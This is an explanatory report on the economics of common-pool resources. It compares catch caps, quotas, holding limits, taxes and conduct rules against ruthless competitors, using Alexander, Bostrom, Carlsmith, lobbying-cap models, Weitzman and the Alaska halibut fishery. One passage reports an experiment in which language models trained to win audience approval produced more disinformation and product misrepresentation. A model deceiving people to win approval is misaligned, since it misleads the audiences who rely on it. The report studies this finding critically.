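# Rules that keep the most ruthless competitors from capturing shared resources

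## How does competition reward those who give up the most?

Economists call a shared resource a common-pool resource when it is hard to keep anyone from using it and whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. Fish in the open sea are the standard example, and groundwater and common grazing land are others. Most research on such resources is about how to keep users from exhausting them. A separate question is who ends up holding the resource. Often it is those who gave up something else to get it, such as the crew that sails in weather the other boats sit out, or the firm that skips a safety test to reach the market first.

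Governments, treaty bodies and the users themselves have tried to keep the most ruthless competitors from capturing shared resources. They have limited the total catch, handed out individual quotas, capped what one owner may hold, taxed heavy users and banned certain dangerous practices. Researchers now propose some of the same rules for the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). How well these rules can work depends on why ruthless competitors gain an advantage and how fast it grows.

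A ruthless agent is a person, firm, state or AI system that gives up its other values whenever doing so wins it a larger share of resources. A restrained agent spends part of its resources on things it values for their own sake, which makes it somewhat less competitive. Both terms describe conduct rather than motive, so a ruthless firm may have kind owners who fear bankruptcy.

### A lake with a thousand fish farms

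In *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, Scott Alexander (2017) gives the example of a thousand identical fish farms on one lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand farms wipes out the profit. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, every farm makes a profit of $700 a month.

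Then one owner switches the filter off. That farm now earns $999 and the others earn $699. However many owners have already switched off, the next one to do so saves $300 and loses $1 to dirtier water, a gain of $299, while the other farms together lose $999. So the owners keep switching off. Once 300 have done so, the polluters earn $700, the same as everyone earned with all the filters running. At 400, the polluters earn $600 and the farms that still filter earn $300. When all 1,000 have switched off, nobody earns anything.

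The shared resource here is the clean water. Alexander picked fish farming as the example because the usual market remedy, dividing the resource among private owners, fails on a lake, where waste drifts across any boundary the owners draw.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, described a pattern shared by the lake, arms races, sweatshops and a dozen other cases. (Moloch, a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem, stands for a system that continues even though nobody in it likes the result.) In a competition for some good X, competitors get a chance to gain more of X by sacrificing something else they value. The ones who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the others eventually disappear. Once all the remaining competitors have made it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have lost the value and are all worse off. The process then repeats with another value.

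Competition can eliminate a value in two ways. Alexander's garment manufacturer would like to pay the workers more but would lose customers to cheaper rivals, and so adopts the rivals' methods. On Alexander's imaginary island of artistic rats, one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. It loses fewer of its young in each generation and eventually makes up the whole population, even if no other rat changes its mind.

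### Bostrom's eudaemonic agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had worked out the replacement route ten years earlier, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which people can copy human minds into software. Some copies outsource more and more of their mental functions to specialist modules, until perhaps no conscious being remains. Others stay conscious but give up humor, love, games and art for unbroken work. Bostrom called agents that keep consciousness and such interests eudaemonic, after the Greek word for flourishing. These are the restrained agents of this report. He contrasted them with fitness-maximizers, the ruthless agents, which do whatever spreads their own kind fastest. He argued that when the two kinds coexist, the fitness-maximizers prevail even if they start as a small minority.

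Bostrom argued that nobody has good grounds for ruling out this future, though he did not predict it. He also argued that past progress is weak evidence that competition will keep favoring what people care about.

Bostrom also distinguished two meanings of "outcompeted." Eudaemonic agents might lose their resources and go extinct, as happens when one species displaces another. Or they might keep their resources, and perhaps their numbers, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He considered the second outcome a disaster too, because the fitness-maximizers would take up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use.

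### A model with two types

Bostrom attached no numbers to this contest, but a simple model can quantify it. Each round, an agent's holdings multiply by a growth factor g times the fraction it reinvests. Ruthless agents reinvest everything, so their holdings grow by a factor of g. Restrained agents spend a fraction v on what they value and reinvest the rest, so theirs grow by a factor of g(1 − v). Because g cancels out, the ratio of ruthless to restrained holdings grows by a factor of 1/(1 − v) every round, whether the economy is booming or flat.

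Suppose v is 10%, so the ratio grows by about 11% a round, and ruthless agents start with 1% of everything, a ratio of 1 to 99. They hold half when the ratio reaches 1, which is 99 times its starting value. That takes ln 99 / ln(1/0.9), or 43.6 rounds, so they pass half in round 44. They pass 90%, a ratio of 9, in round 65.

| Round | Held by ruthless agents | Held by restrained agents |
|---|---|---|
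| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 20 | 7.7% | 92.3% |
| 30 | 19.2% | 80.8% |
| 44 | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 65 | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Little changes in the first 20 rounds. Most of the change comes between rounds 20 and 65, when the ruthless agents are no longer small.

Ruthless agents increase their share faster when they give up more. If restrained agents spend 1% on what they value, ruthless agents need 458 rounds to hold more than half of the total, but they need only seven if restrained agents spend 50%. The time this takes depends on the length of a round, which might be a season for a fishing fleet. Bostrom thought that a population of copied minds could double in days or less.

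Both of Bostrom's senses of "outcompeted" appear in the model, and which one applies depends on whether the resource can grow. If it can grow and g is 1.2, the restrained agents' holdings rise by 8% a round. After 65 rounds, they are about 149 times their starting size but less than a tenth of the total. If the total is fixed, as in a fishery where the whole catch is already claimed, any gain for one agent is a loss for another, and the restrained agents lose about nine-tenths of their starting holdings over the same 65 rounds.

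When total resources are growing, the outcome is harder to judge than Bostrom's word "disaster" suggests. As he points out, ruthless agents may enlarge the total, and restrained agents can be better off with a small share of a much larger total. On his account, the quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents hold is what counts, and a falling share matters only as a warning about that quantity.

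### What the model assumes

A ruthless competitor keeps growing relative to its rivals only if its holdings compound. On Alexander's lake, holdings don't compound by themselves. The first polluter makes $300 a month more than the neighbors, and that lead stays the same. The polluter can take over the lake only by using the extra money to buy more farms. Anything that prevents competitors from using their gains to make further gains, such as a site with no room for expansion, also stops this relative growth.

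The model also assumes that agents never change type. Real owners imitate each other, and if restrained agents copy whoever is ahead, the ruthless take over faster than the table shows. Even a small flow the other way prevents a complete takeover. Suppose that after each round's growth, a fraction m of ruthless holdings passes to restrained owners, because heirs have different tastes or founders retire and start giving money away. If m is smaller than v, the restrained fraction settles at m/v instead of sinking toward zero. With m at 1% and v at 10%, restrained agents keep a tenth of everything indefinitely. If m is at least as large as v, they end up with nearly all of it. Bostrom noted that if eudaemonic agents sometimes turn into fitness-maximizers, or have children who do, the eudaemonic type dies out unless there is an equal flow back.

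The model assumes that whatever restrained agents spend on their values does nothing for their growth, and this is the assumption that fails most often in ordinary life. Parents will pay more for a safer car seat, so a manufacturer that skimps on safety loses sales. If spending 10% on safety raises a firm's growth factor by more than 11%, the careful firm outgrows the careless one, and competition favors safety.

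Alexander described several limits on how far competition erodes other values. In his example, a coffee plantation can't let quality drop too far or Americans stop buying, and it can't let wages drop too far or the workers leave. A master who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so cruelty eventually becomes unprofitable. In times of plenty, nobody has to be efficient to survive. But he worried that these limits fail easily. The market stops protecting customers' health if the plantation finds a pesticide that makes them ill without their knowing the cause, and it stops protecting the pickers if a machine can do their work. It never protected values that neither buyers nor workers hold, such as the survival of a rare bird on the plantation's land, or bystanders whom a product endangers. Competition tends to erode values that no paying party holds or that paying parties cannot check.

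In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran an experiment to test the part about checking. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning versions and, in one variant, also on the audience's reasons. A separate model inspected the texts for falsehoods and other harms.

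Training the models to win approval worked, but most of the harms rose too, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. El and Zou tracked five measures of harm in each of the two models, and nine of the ten results got worse under both training methods. The largest jump was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while the trained model won 57.5% of its contests against the untrained one.

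The details fit the mechanism less well. After training, Llama's posts won slightly more often but contained less disinformation, down from 7.8% to 5.5% in the variant with reasons. Qwen's sales pitches misdescribed the product more often under the simpler method, 1.4% of the time instead of 0.9%, but sales barely rose. Apart from populist rhetoric in the campaign texts, which was common from the start, every harm stayed below 8% of texts. The design also doesn't show that the false claims caused the wins, since the audience may have liked a more vivid style that came with them. The experiment is decent evidence that selecting for an audience's approval can erode honesty when the audience can't check the facts. It is much weaker evidence of how large an advantage dishonesty gives, and the whole timetable depends on that advantage, v.

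### Contests that all would end, and contests that one side wants

The lake and the two-type model differ in a way that matters for any remedy, although they look similar. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argued that writers on the subject often conflate two problems, and he named *Meditations on Moloch* as an example.

One is the negative-sum contest, which leaves every participant worse off than some arrangement open to them all. The lake is an example, since each owner prefers $700 to nothing. An arms race is another if both states would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere. Nobody wants the bad outcome, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that the parties can negotiate their way out, and more so as technology makes promises easier to verify and enforce. When Alexander's fish farmers sign a pact to run their filters, the one owner who stays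 outside earns $999, and the pact collapses. The farmers already agree that clean water is worth having, but they need a way to catch and punish whoever breaks the pact.

The other problem arises when one side gains more from the contest than from any deal it is likely to get. Carlsmith analyzes it using the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy their rivals use, so their values are not in themselves a handicap. In the two-type model, restrained agents would copy their rivals by reinvesting everything until the contest ends, and only then start spending on what they value. They would then keep their 99%. This works only if the contest does end and the agents can postpone what they value, as they perhaps could with leisure but not with a safety test that has to come before a launch.

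Carlsmith listed other cases where copying fails. Some agents will not lie or steal, even though their rivals will. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering that a decent agent refuses to cause. An agent that protects fragile human bodies takes on a burden that an unconcerned rival avoids, and an agent that stops to reflect may lose to one that never does. In the extreme case, an agent wants growth for its own sake and so has no reason to accept a truce.

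One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the ruthless party would sign a deal that was certain to bind everyone. A polluting fish farmer would, but a ruthless agent that holds 1% today and expects 90% in 65 rounds would not, because freezing everyone's share at today's level would take away nearly everything it hopes to win. The others could get its consent only by handing over most of what they were trying to protect.

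A rule against such an agent has to work without its consent. Carlsmith thought it could either stop agents of that type from arising or keep them from growing large enough to matter. Bostrom proposed constraints of this sort when he suggested a tax on ruthless methods, a subsidy for eudaemonic ones, and a single world authority to enforce both. Carlsmith thought the best futures probably need a good deal of such constraint, but also called it scary because whoever has the power to impose it may turn out to be tyrannical or may halt growth and learning.

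Delay also has opposite effects in the two cases. On the lake, worsening conditions build support for a deal. Once 400 filters are off, the owner who switched off first goes from farm to farm asking for one. Where a ruthless minority is gaining, delay weakens the side that wants the rule. Restrained agents hold 99% of everything at the start but less than a tenth after 65 rounds, and their ability to impose a limit shrinks with their share.

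## What can a rule change, in theory?

Suppose the restrained agents can impose any rule they like at the start, while they still hold 99% of everything. The two-type model shows which rules would protect their share. Restrained agents again spend a fraction v = 10% on what they value, so without a rule the ruthless agents' share passes half in round 44. Each rule below applies alone, and everyone obeys it.

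### Limits on quantities

A total cap limits what all users together may hold. Suppose the regulator caps the total at its starting size and cuts everyone's holdings by the same percentage whenever the total exceeds the cap. Equal percentage cuts don't change the ratio between the two types, so the ruthless agents' share still passes half in round 44. The cap may save a fish stock from collapse. But if the resource could have kept growing, the cap hurts the restrained agents, because their holdings shrink when they would otherwise have grown despite their falling share.

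Individual quotas stop the drift if owners can't trade them. Each agent keeps the same fraction of the capped total, and the ruthless stay at 1%. This works however large v is, because reinvesting more no longer brings an agent more of the resource. But quotas preserve whatever distribution exists when they begin, so introducing them in round 44 leaves the ruthless with half permanently. They also cover only one resource, so a ruthless owner can still put the profits into lobbying or into a fishery without quotas.

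If owners can sell their quotas, the drift toward ruthless owners can resume. Ruthless owners spend all their income on buying more quota, while restrained owners spend 90% of theirs, so the ruthless get more than their share of the quotas for sale. Restraint can also make a quota worth less to its owner. A crew that stays in port in bad weather might make $90 from a unit of quota that would earn a reckless crew $100, so both gain from a sale at $95. The sellers are at least paid the value of what they give up, but that does little for a public that wanted careful crews to do the fishing.

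A regulator can try to stop such buying by limiting how much each holder may own. If the limit is 0.5%, 20 ruthless holders can own at most 10% between them, but 200 can own everything. The limit doesn't cap the combined share of ruthless holders, and it gives them a reason to multiply. An owner at the limit can set up a second company, and one of Bostrom's software minds could copy itself.

*Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* reports a similar effect in US states, where laws limiting how much a political action committee (a group that collects and donates campaign money) may give led to more committees, except where the limits were very strict. The paper attributes the increase to bargaining rather than splitting. A moderate cap improves a lobby's bargaining position with the politician, so lobbying becomes more worthwhile and more lobbies form. Through either bargaining or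 splitting, a limit on each giver can raise total contributions.

### Making everyone spend v

A conduct rule targets the ruthless agents' advantage directly. If the law makes every agent spend 10% on safety, ruthless agents' holdings grow by g(1 − v) like everyone else's, and shares stay the same.

But the rule has to cover everything that makes up v. Suppose the restrained agents' 10% consists of 4 points for safety and 6 for leisure, and the law requires only the safety spending. Ruthless agents then reinvest 96% while restrained agents reinvest 90%, so the ruthless agents' share still passes half, but in round 72 instead of round 44. To stop the drift, the regulator also has to protect leisure and any other value that competitors later learn to sacrifice.

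A conduct rule also slows total growth. If 100 units of a resource are split evenly between the two types and g is 1.2, then without a rule the ruthless half grows from 50 to 60 and the restrained half to 54, for a total of 114. Under the conduct rule, both halves grow to 54, for a total of 108. The lost growth may be worth it if the required spending produces something that matters to everyone, such as fewer drowned sailors. If the rule forces agents to spend resources on something they don't care about and nobody else gains from, it is a pure loss.

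### Taxing ruthlessness

Bostrom preferred a tax for this reason. Banning software minds from outsourcing their mental functions would be "simple but crude", he wrote, because outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many productive tasks. Taxing outsourcing and subsidizing eudaemonic minds would instead let outsourcing continue where it brought the greatest returns, and the authorities could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive. He did not want to favor eudaemonic agents everywhere, because many other agents would be harmless or useful to them. Only agents that shrank the total room for eudaemonic life would pose a threat.

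In the two-type model, a tax t on ruthless holdings reduces their growth factor to g(1 − t). Restrained holdings have a growth factor of g(1 − v), so the two types grow at the same rate when t = v. This assumes that neither type receives the tax revenue.

If the revenue goes to restrained agents, who reinvest it, the tax can be lower. In the 100-unit example, the ruthless have 60 after a round's growth and the restrained have 54. A 5% tax takes 3 units from the ruthless and gives them to the restrained, and both end with 57. More generally, let x be the ruthless share. The tax adds t·x/(1 − x) to the restrained agents' growth, measured in units of g, so the two types grow equally when

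1 − t = 1 − v + t·x/(1 − x), which gives t = v(1 − x).

The tax rate is 9.9% when the ruthless hold 1%, 5% when they hold half and 1% when they hold 90%, because a small tax on a large base can then support the few recipients. If the recipients first spend a tenth of the payment on what they value, the rate at one half rises slightly, to about 5.3%. The transfer also keeps the total at 114 instead of reducing it to 108, which illustrates Bostrom's efficiency argument. The model leaves out any effort that taxpayers put into avoiding the tax.

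Setting the tax too low also does less harm when the revenue is returned as transfers. At a fixed tax rate t below v, the ruthless share settles at 1 − t/v, so a 9% tax, one point too low, lets it rise only to 10%. If the government spends the revenue elsewhere, the same tax only delays the takeover, and the ruthless share passes half in round 416.

| Rule, applied from the start | Ruthless share after 65 rounds | What the regulator must observe |
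|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | Nothing |
| Total cap | 90.5% | The total quantity |
| Fixed quotas | 1% | Each user's quantity |
| Tradable quotas | Depends on sales | Each user's quantity and every sale |
| Holding limit of 0.5%, with 20 ruthless holders | At most 10% | Who really owns each holding |
| Conduct rule covering all of v | 1% | Each agent's conduct |
| Conduct rule covering 4 of the 10 points | 40% | One part of each agent's conduct |
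| 10% tax on the ruthless, revenue spent elsewhere | 1% | Each agent's type and holdings |
| 5% tax on the ruthless, revenue to the restrained | 20%, rising toward 50% | Each agent's type and holdings |

Bostrom anticipated the objection that any such scheme is unnecessary because the matter can be left to the market, and he gave three reasons to doubt it. According to the objection, people who value eudaemonic life can spend their own money on it, and nobody thinks that governments must tax investment to protect consumption.

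One of his doubts was that property rights may fail. Ruthless agents who grow powerful enough could rob the others outright or push governments into passing laws that favor them. Even perfect enforcement would not protect resources that nobody owns yet, which the ruthless would reach first. Another doubt was that eudaemonic values might not last. His last doubt was about free riding. A million people may want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one person's spending will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

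The free-rider argument is the strongest case for a subsidy, because it holds even if nobody steals and nobody's values change. The worry about property rights counts against the tax as well as the market, because agents strong enough to seize property or shape legislation are also strong enough to resist a tax collector.

### What the regulator has to see

To tax ruthless agents, a regulator must be able to identify them. Bostrom suggested separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous types. Every ruthless agent would then want to register as eudaemonic. The tax fails if a convincing pretense is enough to pass the test, but it works if passing requires actually spending 10% on the listed values, because an impostor would then give up its advantage. Taxing an activity, as Bostrom proposed for outsourcing, removes the need to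 judge an agent's type, but the regulator must still be able to see the activity.

A regulator could also avoid the problem by taxing everyone's holdings at the same rate and returning the money in equal payments per head. If ruthless agents make up 1% of the population, a 10% tax would hold their share of total holdings at about 9.5%. The regulator would need to know only what each agent owns and how many agents there are. But ruthless agents could collect more payments by splitting or copying themselves. If they became half of the population this way, their share would settle at about 70%.

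Conduct is sometimes easier to observe than quantity. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman gave the example of an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby waterways. Nobody can readily measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has installed the required equipment. An inspector can likewise check the filters on Alexander's lake. Sometimes the difficulty is choosing what to measure. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing AI by the tokens (small pieces of text) it produces rather than by its arithmetic operations, because under a tax on operations a more efficient model could do the same work for half the tax.

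### When a limit on effort backfires

The rules discussed so far act on holdings that compound over many rounds. In a contest for a single prize, limiting how much each competitor may put in is the obvious remedy, but it can increase the total they put in, as Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998).

In their model, two lobbyists want the same government contract, and the politician gives it to whichever spends more. Neither gets the money back, so economists call this an all-pay auction. Suppose the contract is worth 10 to the stronger lobbyist and 6 to the weaker one. Neither can settle on a fixed bid, because the other could bid slightly more, so both choose at random. The stronger bids anything between 0 and 6 with equal likelihood. The weaker bids nothing 40% of the time and otherwise chooses from the same range in the same way. On average, the stronger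 lobbyist spends 3 and the weaker 1.8, for a total of 4.8, and the stronger wins 70% of the time.

If each bid is now capped at 2.9, two lobbyists who both bid the maximum tie and have even chances. For the weaker lobbyist, a 50% chance at a prize worth 6 is worth 3, slightly more than the bid, and the stronger lobbyist can no longer discourage the weaker one from bidding by going higher. Both therefore bid 2.9 every time. Total spending rises to 5.8, and the stronger lobbyist's chance of winning falls to 50%.

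All of the increase comes from the weaker side, whose average spending goes from 1.8 to 2.9. If the weaker lobbyist is the restrained agent, the cap improves its odds, but only by leading it to spend more.

This happens only when the cap falls in a narrow range. If the prize is worth 10 to one lobbyist and 6 to the other, only caps between 2.4 and 3 raise total spending. A cap between 3 and 6 changes neither expected spending nor the odds of winning, and a cap below 2.4 reduces spending. At a cap of 1, the two lobbyists spend 2 between them. The stronger one's expected gain is 4, the same as with no cap, and the weaker one's rises from 0 to 2. A strict limit is therefore a much safer way to reduce wasteful effort than a moderate one.

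Todd Kaplan and David Wettstein, in a 2006 comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, pointed out that competitors can often get around a cap by paying a fine, risking punishment or finding another way to spend. The University of Oregon kept to strict rules on recruiting college athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. If both lobbyists face the same extra cost for exceeding the cap, each decides how much to spend in total, including fines and workarounds, and the cap doesn't change that decision. In the lobbying example, total cost stays at 4.8 and the stronger side's chance of winning stays at 70%, but the politician receives less money.

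In their reply, Che and Gale (2006) showed that a flexible cap still backfires if it hurts the stronger side more. Suppose one lobbyist is especially good at raising money. A cap that pushes this lobbyist into other kinds of effort narrows its lead, so the weaker one competes harder and their combined costs rise. Fines for exceeding the cap leave combined costs unchanged, but a penalty that adds the same cost for both lobbyists, such as prison, can raise them.

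The result also depends on how the winner is chosen and how many people compete. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, found that the perverse effect disappears if the contest works like a lottery, where the highest bidder is likely but not certain to win. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, found that with many contestants, a binding cap lowers total bids unless each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. A small change in the cap has a small effect in a large contest because everyone faces nearly the same competitors, whereas in a two-person contest each side faces a different opponent, and a small change can lead a discouraged bidder to compete hard.

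In a laboratory experiment, Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2016) found that bid caps and tie-breaking rules that favored weaker contestants made them less discouraged, and that caps could raise total bids. Evidence from actual politics is more limited. Inflation-adjusted spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, while contributions were limited, but Che and Gale called such evidence inconclusive because much else changed.

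Limits therefore risk backfiring mainly where a few unequal rivals compete and the winner takes the whole prize. A research race might meet those conditions, but a fishery with hundreds of boats doesn't. Che and Gale noted that limits on research spending could increase total spending and bring an invention sooner, which would defeat the purpose of a limit meant to slow a race.

### A cap or a tax when the regulator is unsure

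If a regulator knew every cost and benefit, a cap and a tax could produce the same result. Weitzman asked which works better when the regulator has to choose before knowing the costs. In his model, a regulator who wants producers to supply something useful, such as clean air, can either order a quantity or set a price and let them respond. For pollution, that means capping emissions or taxing them. Under a cap, the regulator knows how much cleaning up will happen but not what it will cost, while under a tax the regulator knows what the last unit of cleaning up will cost but not how much will happen.

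He measured the advantage of a price over a quantity as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″².

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. C″ is how quickly marginal cost rises as producers supply more, and B″ is how quickly marginal benefit changes, which is negative because marginal benefit falls. A cap is better if marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises, and a tax is better if it falls more slowly. In Weitzman's approximation, if marginal benefit falls three times as fast as marginal cost rises, the expected loss from choosing the wrong amount is nine times as large under a tax as under a cap. If it falls a third as fast, the expected loss under a tax is a ninth of the loss under a cap.

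Marginal benefit falls quickly near a threshold. Weitzman gave the examples of the pollution level that makes a river just unfit for swimming and the level of defense that just neutralizes an opponent's offense. Near such a point, a small shortfall does great damage, so the regulator needs to control the quantity. Where each extra unit does about as much damage as the last, a tax equal to that damage per unit lets producers find the cheapest response. Climate change is closer to this case. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that a price on greenhouse gases brings several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit.

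The number of producers also matters. When there are many and their costs vary independently, a single price leads the low-cost ones to produce more and the high-cost ones less, without the regulator having to know which is which. Tradable quotas offer much the same efficiency under a fixed total. However, Williams showed in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. This is one way to defend a ban on quota sales if the public cares who does the fishing, because a ton of fish landed by a careful crew is then not a perfect substitute for a ton landed by a reckless one.

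Critics objected that Weitzman compared a cap only with a single price, when a tax whose rate varies with the amount can do better than either. Zi Yang Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, lets the regulator use any such tax but assumes the regulator knows less. Kang's regulator knows how much people want the good and how much harm an average unit does, but not whose use is harmful, and picks the policy with the best result in the worst case. For harmful goods, that policy is a ceiling on each user's quantity. The worst case is that the people who want the good most also do the most harm per unit, because they will pay almost any tax and keep using it. If the regulator knows that the people who want the good most do less harm per unit than others, a uniform tax becomes the better choice. Ruthless agents resemble the worst case because they want the resource badly and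 cut the most corners in using it, so Kang's result favors ceilings against them.

The regulator in the two-type model is similarly uncertain about v. If the tax on ruthless agents is 10% but their true advantage is 12%, their share settles at about 17% when the revenue goes to restrained agents, but passes half in round 205 when it goes elsewhere. Fixed quotas hold their share at 1% whatever v is, but also prevent every useful transfer of the resource. If the harm rises evenly with the ruthless share, missing the target by a few points does little harm, and the tax is the better choice. If ruthless agents can rewrite the rules once their share passes some threshold, the same miss could be permanent, and quotas are better despite the transfers they prevent.

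## Do catch limits and individual quotas end the race to fish?

Governments have tried nearly all of these rules on fisheries, some of them for decades, and have kept records of the catch. Knowing what happens in a fishery without rules helps in judging what a rule changes.

### Fishing with no limit

The economist H. Scott Gordon explained in 1954 why valuable fishing grounds often leave fishermen poor. Economists usually combine his argument with the biologist Milner Schaefer's equation for how a fish stock grows. Lindroos's *One-player game* sets out the combined model in a few lines.

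A stock of x tonnes adds Rx(1 − x/K) tonnes a year. K is the largest stock the sea can support, and R is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Effort, E, is the number of boats working all year, and each boat catches a fraction q of the stock. The catch is therefore qEx. When the catch equals the growth, the stock stops changing, at

x = K(1 − qE/R).

More boats mean a smaller stock, so each boat catches less. If fish sell at a price p and a boat costs c a year, including what the crew could earn elsewhere, the fleet's profit is

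pqEK(1 − qE/R) − cE.

Economists call this profit the rent. It has the form aE − bE², where a = pqK − c and b = pq²K/R. It peaks at E = a/2b and falls to zero at E = a/b. A single owner would stop at the peak. With free entry, boats keep arriving as long as there is any profit, so the fleet grows to twice the size a single owner would choose.

For example, suppose the sea can support 100,000 tonnes of fish, R is 0.4 and each boat catches 0.1% of the stock a year. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne and a boat costs $20,000 a year. A single owner would run 160 boats and make a profit of $6.4 million a year. Free entry brings in 320 boats, which together make no profit and land a third less fish than the single owner's fleet.

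Fisheries with a few independent users, such as companies or countries, fall between these extremes. Each user considers how much an extra boat reduces its own catch but ignores how much it reduces everyone else's. If there are n equal users, each picks the effort e that satisfies a − b(E + e) = 0, and total effort E is 2n/(n + 1) times the single owner's.

| Independent users | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly rent |
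|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 60,000 | 9,600 | $6.4 million |
| 3 | 240 | 40,000 | 9,600 | $4.8 million |
| 9 | 288 | 28,000 | 8,064 | $2.3 million |
| Free entry | 320 | 20,000 | 6,400 | $0 |

Three users already do much of the damage. They run half as many boats again as a single owner and catch no more fish.

Open access also drives out careful crews. With 320 boats, each boat's catch brings in $20,000 and just covers its costs, so a crew that spends another $2,000 a year on safety loses money. If reckless crews can run a boat for $18,000, they keep entering until there are 328 boats and each catch brings in only $18,000, at which point even ordinary crews can't stay. In the single owner's fishery, each boat brings in $60,000, so a crew could pay for the extra safety and still make a large profit.

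### What a total cap does to the race

Suppose a regulator caps the yearly catch at 9,600 tonnes, the amount the single owner would take, and closes the season when the fleet reaches it. If the stock starts at 60,000 tonnes, the cap keeps it there. But anyone may still enter, so boats join until their costs use up all the rent. With a catch worth $9.6 million and a cost of $20,000 a boat, that happens at 480 boats, three times as many as the job needs and one and a half times as many as with no rule. They reach the cap in four months and sit idle for the other eight.

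The season gets much shorter if the boats have other work for the rest of the year. If owners pay the $20,000 only in proportion to the time they spend on this fishery, plus $2,000 to gear up, the rent before gearing-up costs is $6.4 million. That is enough to attract 3,200 boats, which reach the cap in 18 days.

A boat's share of the catch now depends on its speed relative to the others, which creates the race to fish. In the fleet of 480, one owner who doubles a boat's catching power nearly doubles its income, from $20,000 to $39,900, and would pay almost $19,900 a year to do so. Once every owner has done it, each earns $20,000 again and the season lasts two months. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, describe fishermen who buy more and larger vessels than they should for this reason. Fishermen can also reach the catch sooner by sailing into storms, which costs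 them no money unless something goes wrong.

An individual quota removes the reward for speed. If each of 160 boats has the right to 60 tonnes, a faster boat finishes earlier but lands the same amount. A crew can wait for better weather or a better price. If it spends an extra $2,000 on safety, its profit falls from $40,000 to $38,000, but it stays in business. A crew that saves the $2,000 still earns more, which matters if quotas are for sale, but it can no longer take the careful crew's fish.

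### The Alaska halibut derby

Alaska's halibut fishery had a total catch limit and open entry for years, then kept the same kind of limit but replaced open entry with individual quotas. Crews catch halibut, a large flatfish, on long lines of baited hooks. A joint U.S.-Canadian commission sets the catch limits, and a regional council in Alaska decides how American fishermen divide the U.S. share.

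As more boats joined, the managers had to close the season sooner and sooner. By the early 1990s, the main grounds opened for only two or three days a year. The Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, a state agency, described short, hectic, "derby-like" openings that were dangerous for small vessels in bad weather. An owner who stayed in port could lose a large part of the year's halibut income. The Environmental Defense Fund's case study *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* reports that the fleet landed its whole limit of about 43 million pounds in those few days.

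Larger boats did better. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) reported that catcher vessels over 60 feet long made up an average of 5% of the halibut fleet between 1985 and 1990. Together with a small number of freezer vessels, they took 28.5% of the catch. These figures show how much the owner of a small boat stood to gain by getting a larger one, but they don't measure the effect of the derby, because bigger boats would catch more under any rule.

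The derby was wasteful in other ways. Crews put out more line than they had time to haul back and cut some of it loose. The abandoned hooks kept killing fish, which is known as ghost fishing. Processors received a year's supply at once and had to freeze most of it.

The derby was a negative-sum contest, like the one on Alexander's lake, but the regional council debated limiting entry for 14 years before quotas began in 1995, according to *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program for Sablefish and Halibut Longline* by Pautzke and Oliver (1997), the council's two senior staff members. Fishermen who would all be better off without the race can still disagree about who gets how much, and far more is at stake in dividing permanent quotas than in a single season. The council based the shares on past landings, which favored the owners who had done best in the derby. Basing shares on past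 catches can also make the race worse during the talks, because each fish landed may count toward a larger quota.

### What changed in 1995

The season grew from a few days to about eight months, from mid-March to mid-November. The number of boats landing halibut fell from about 3,400 in 1994 to 2,000 in 1995, and the fleet kept shrinking afterward. The decline was partly deliberate. According to the federal report *Changes Under Alaska's Halibut IFQ Program, 1995 through 2006*, the council wanted some owners to combine their quotas because it expected a longer, slower season to raise the price paid at the dock, make fishing safer and reduce waste. DiCosimo notes in *Design Features of a Catch Share Plan for Commercial Halibut and Sablefish* that the council also set low limits on consolidation.

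EDF reports that fishermen have rarely exceeded their catch limits since then, and that ghost fishing and the accidental catch of other species have fallen substantially. EDF campaigns for such quotas, but these results are what the model would predict. A crew with eight months to fish has time to retrieve its gear. EDF also describes the jobs that disappeared as short-term, unstable and often badly paid. That may be fair, but the people who held them had no say in the trade-off. Most of those who did receive quota received very little. *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program*, a survey of Alaska fishermen, reports that in November 1995 about 3,000 people, 57% of all holders, together owned less than 11% of the quota.

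The price is harder to interpret. Fresh halibut sells for more than frozen, and a long season lets buyers sell it fresh for most of the year. But the price also depends on the catch limit, which changes every year, so simply comparing prices before and after 1995 would mix the effects of the longer season and the catch limit.

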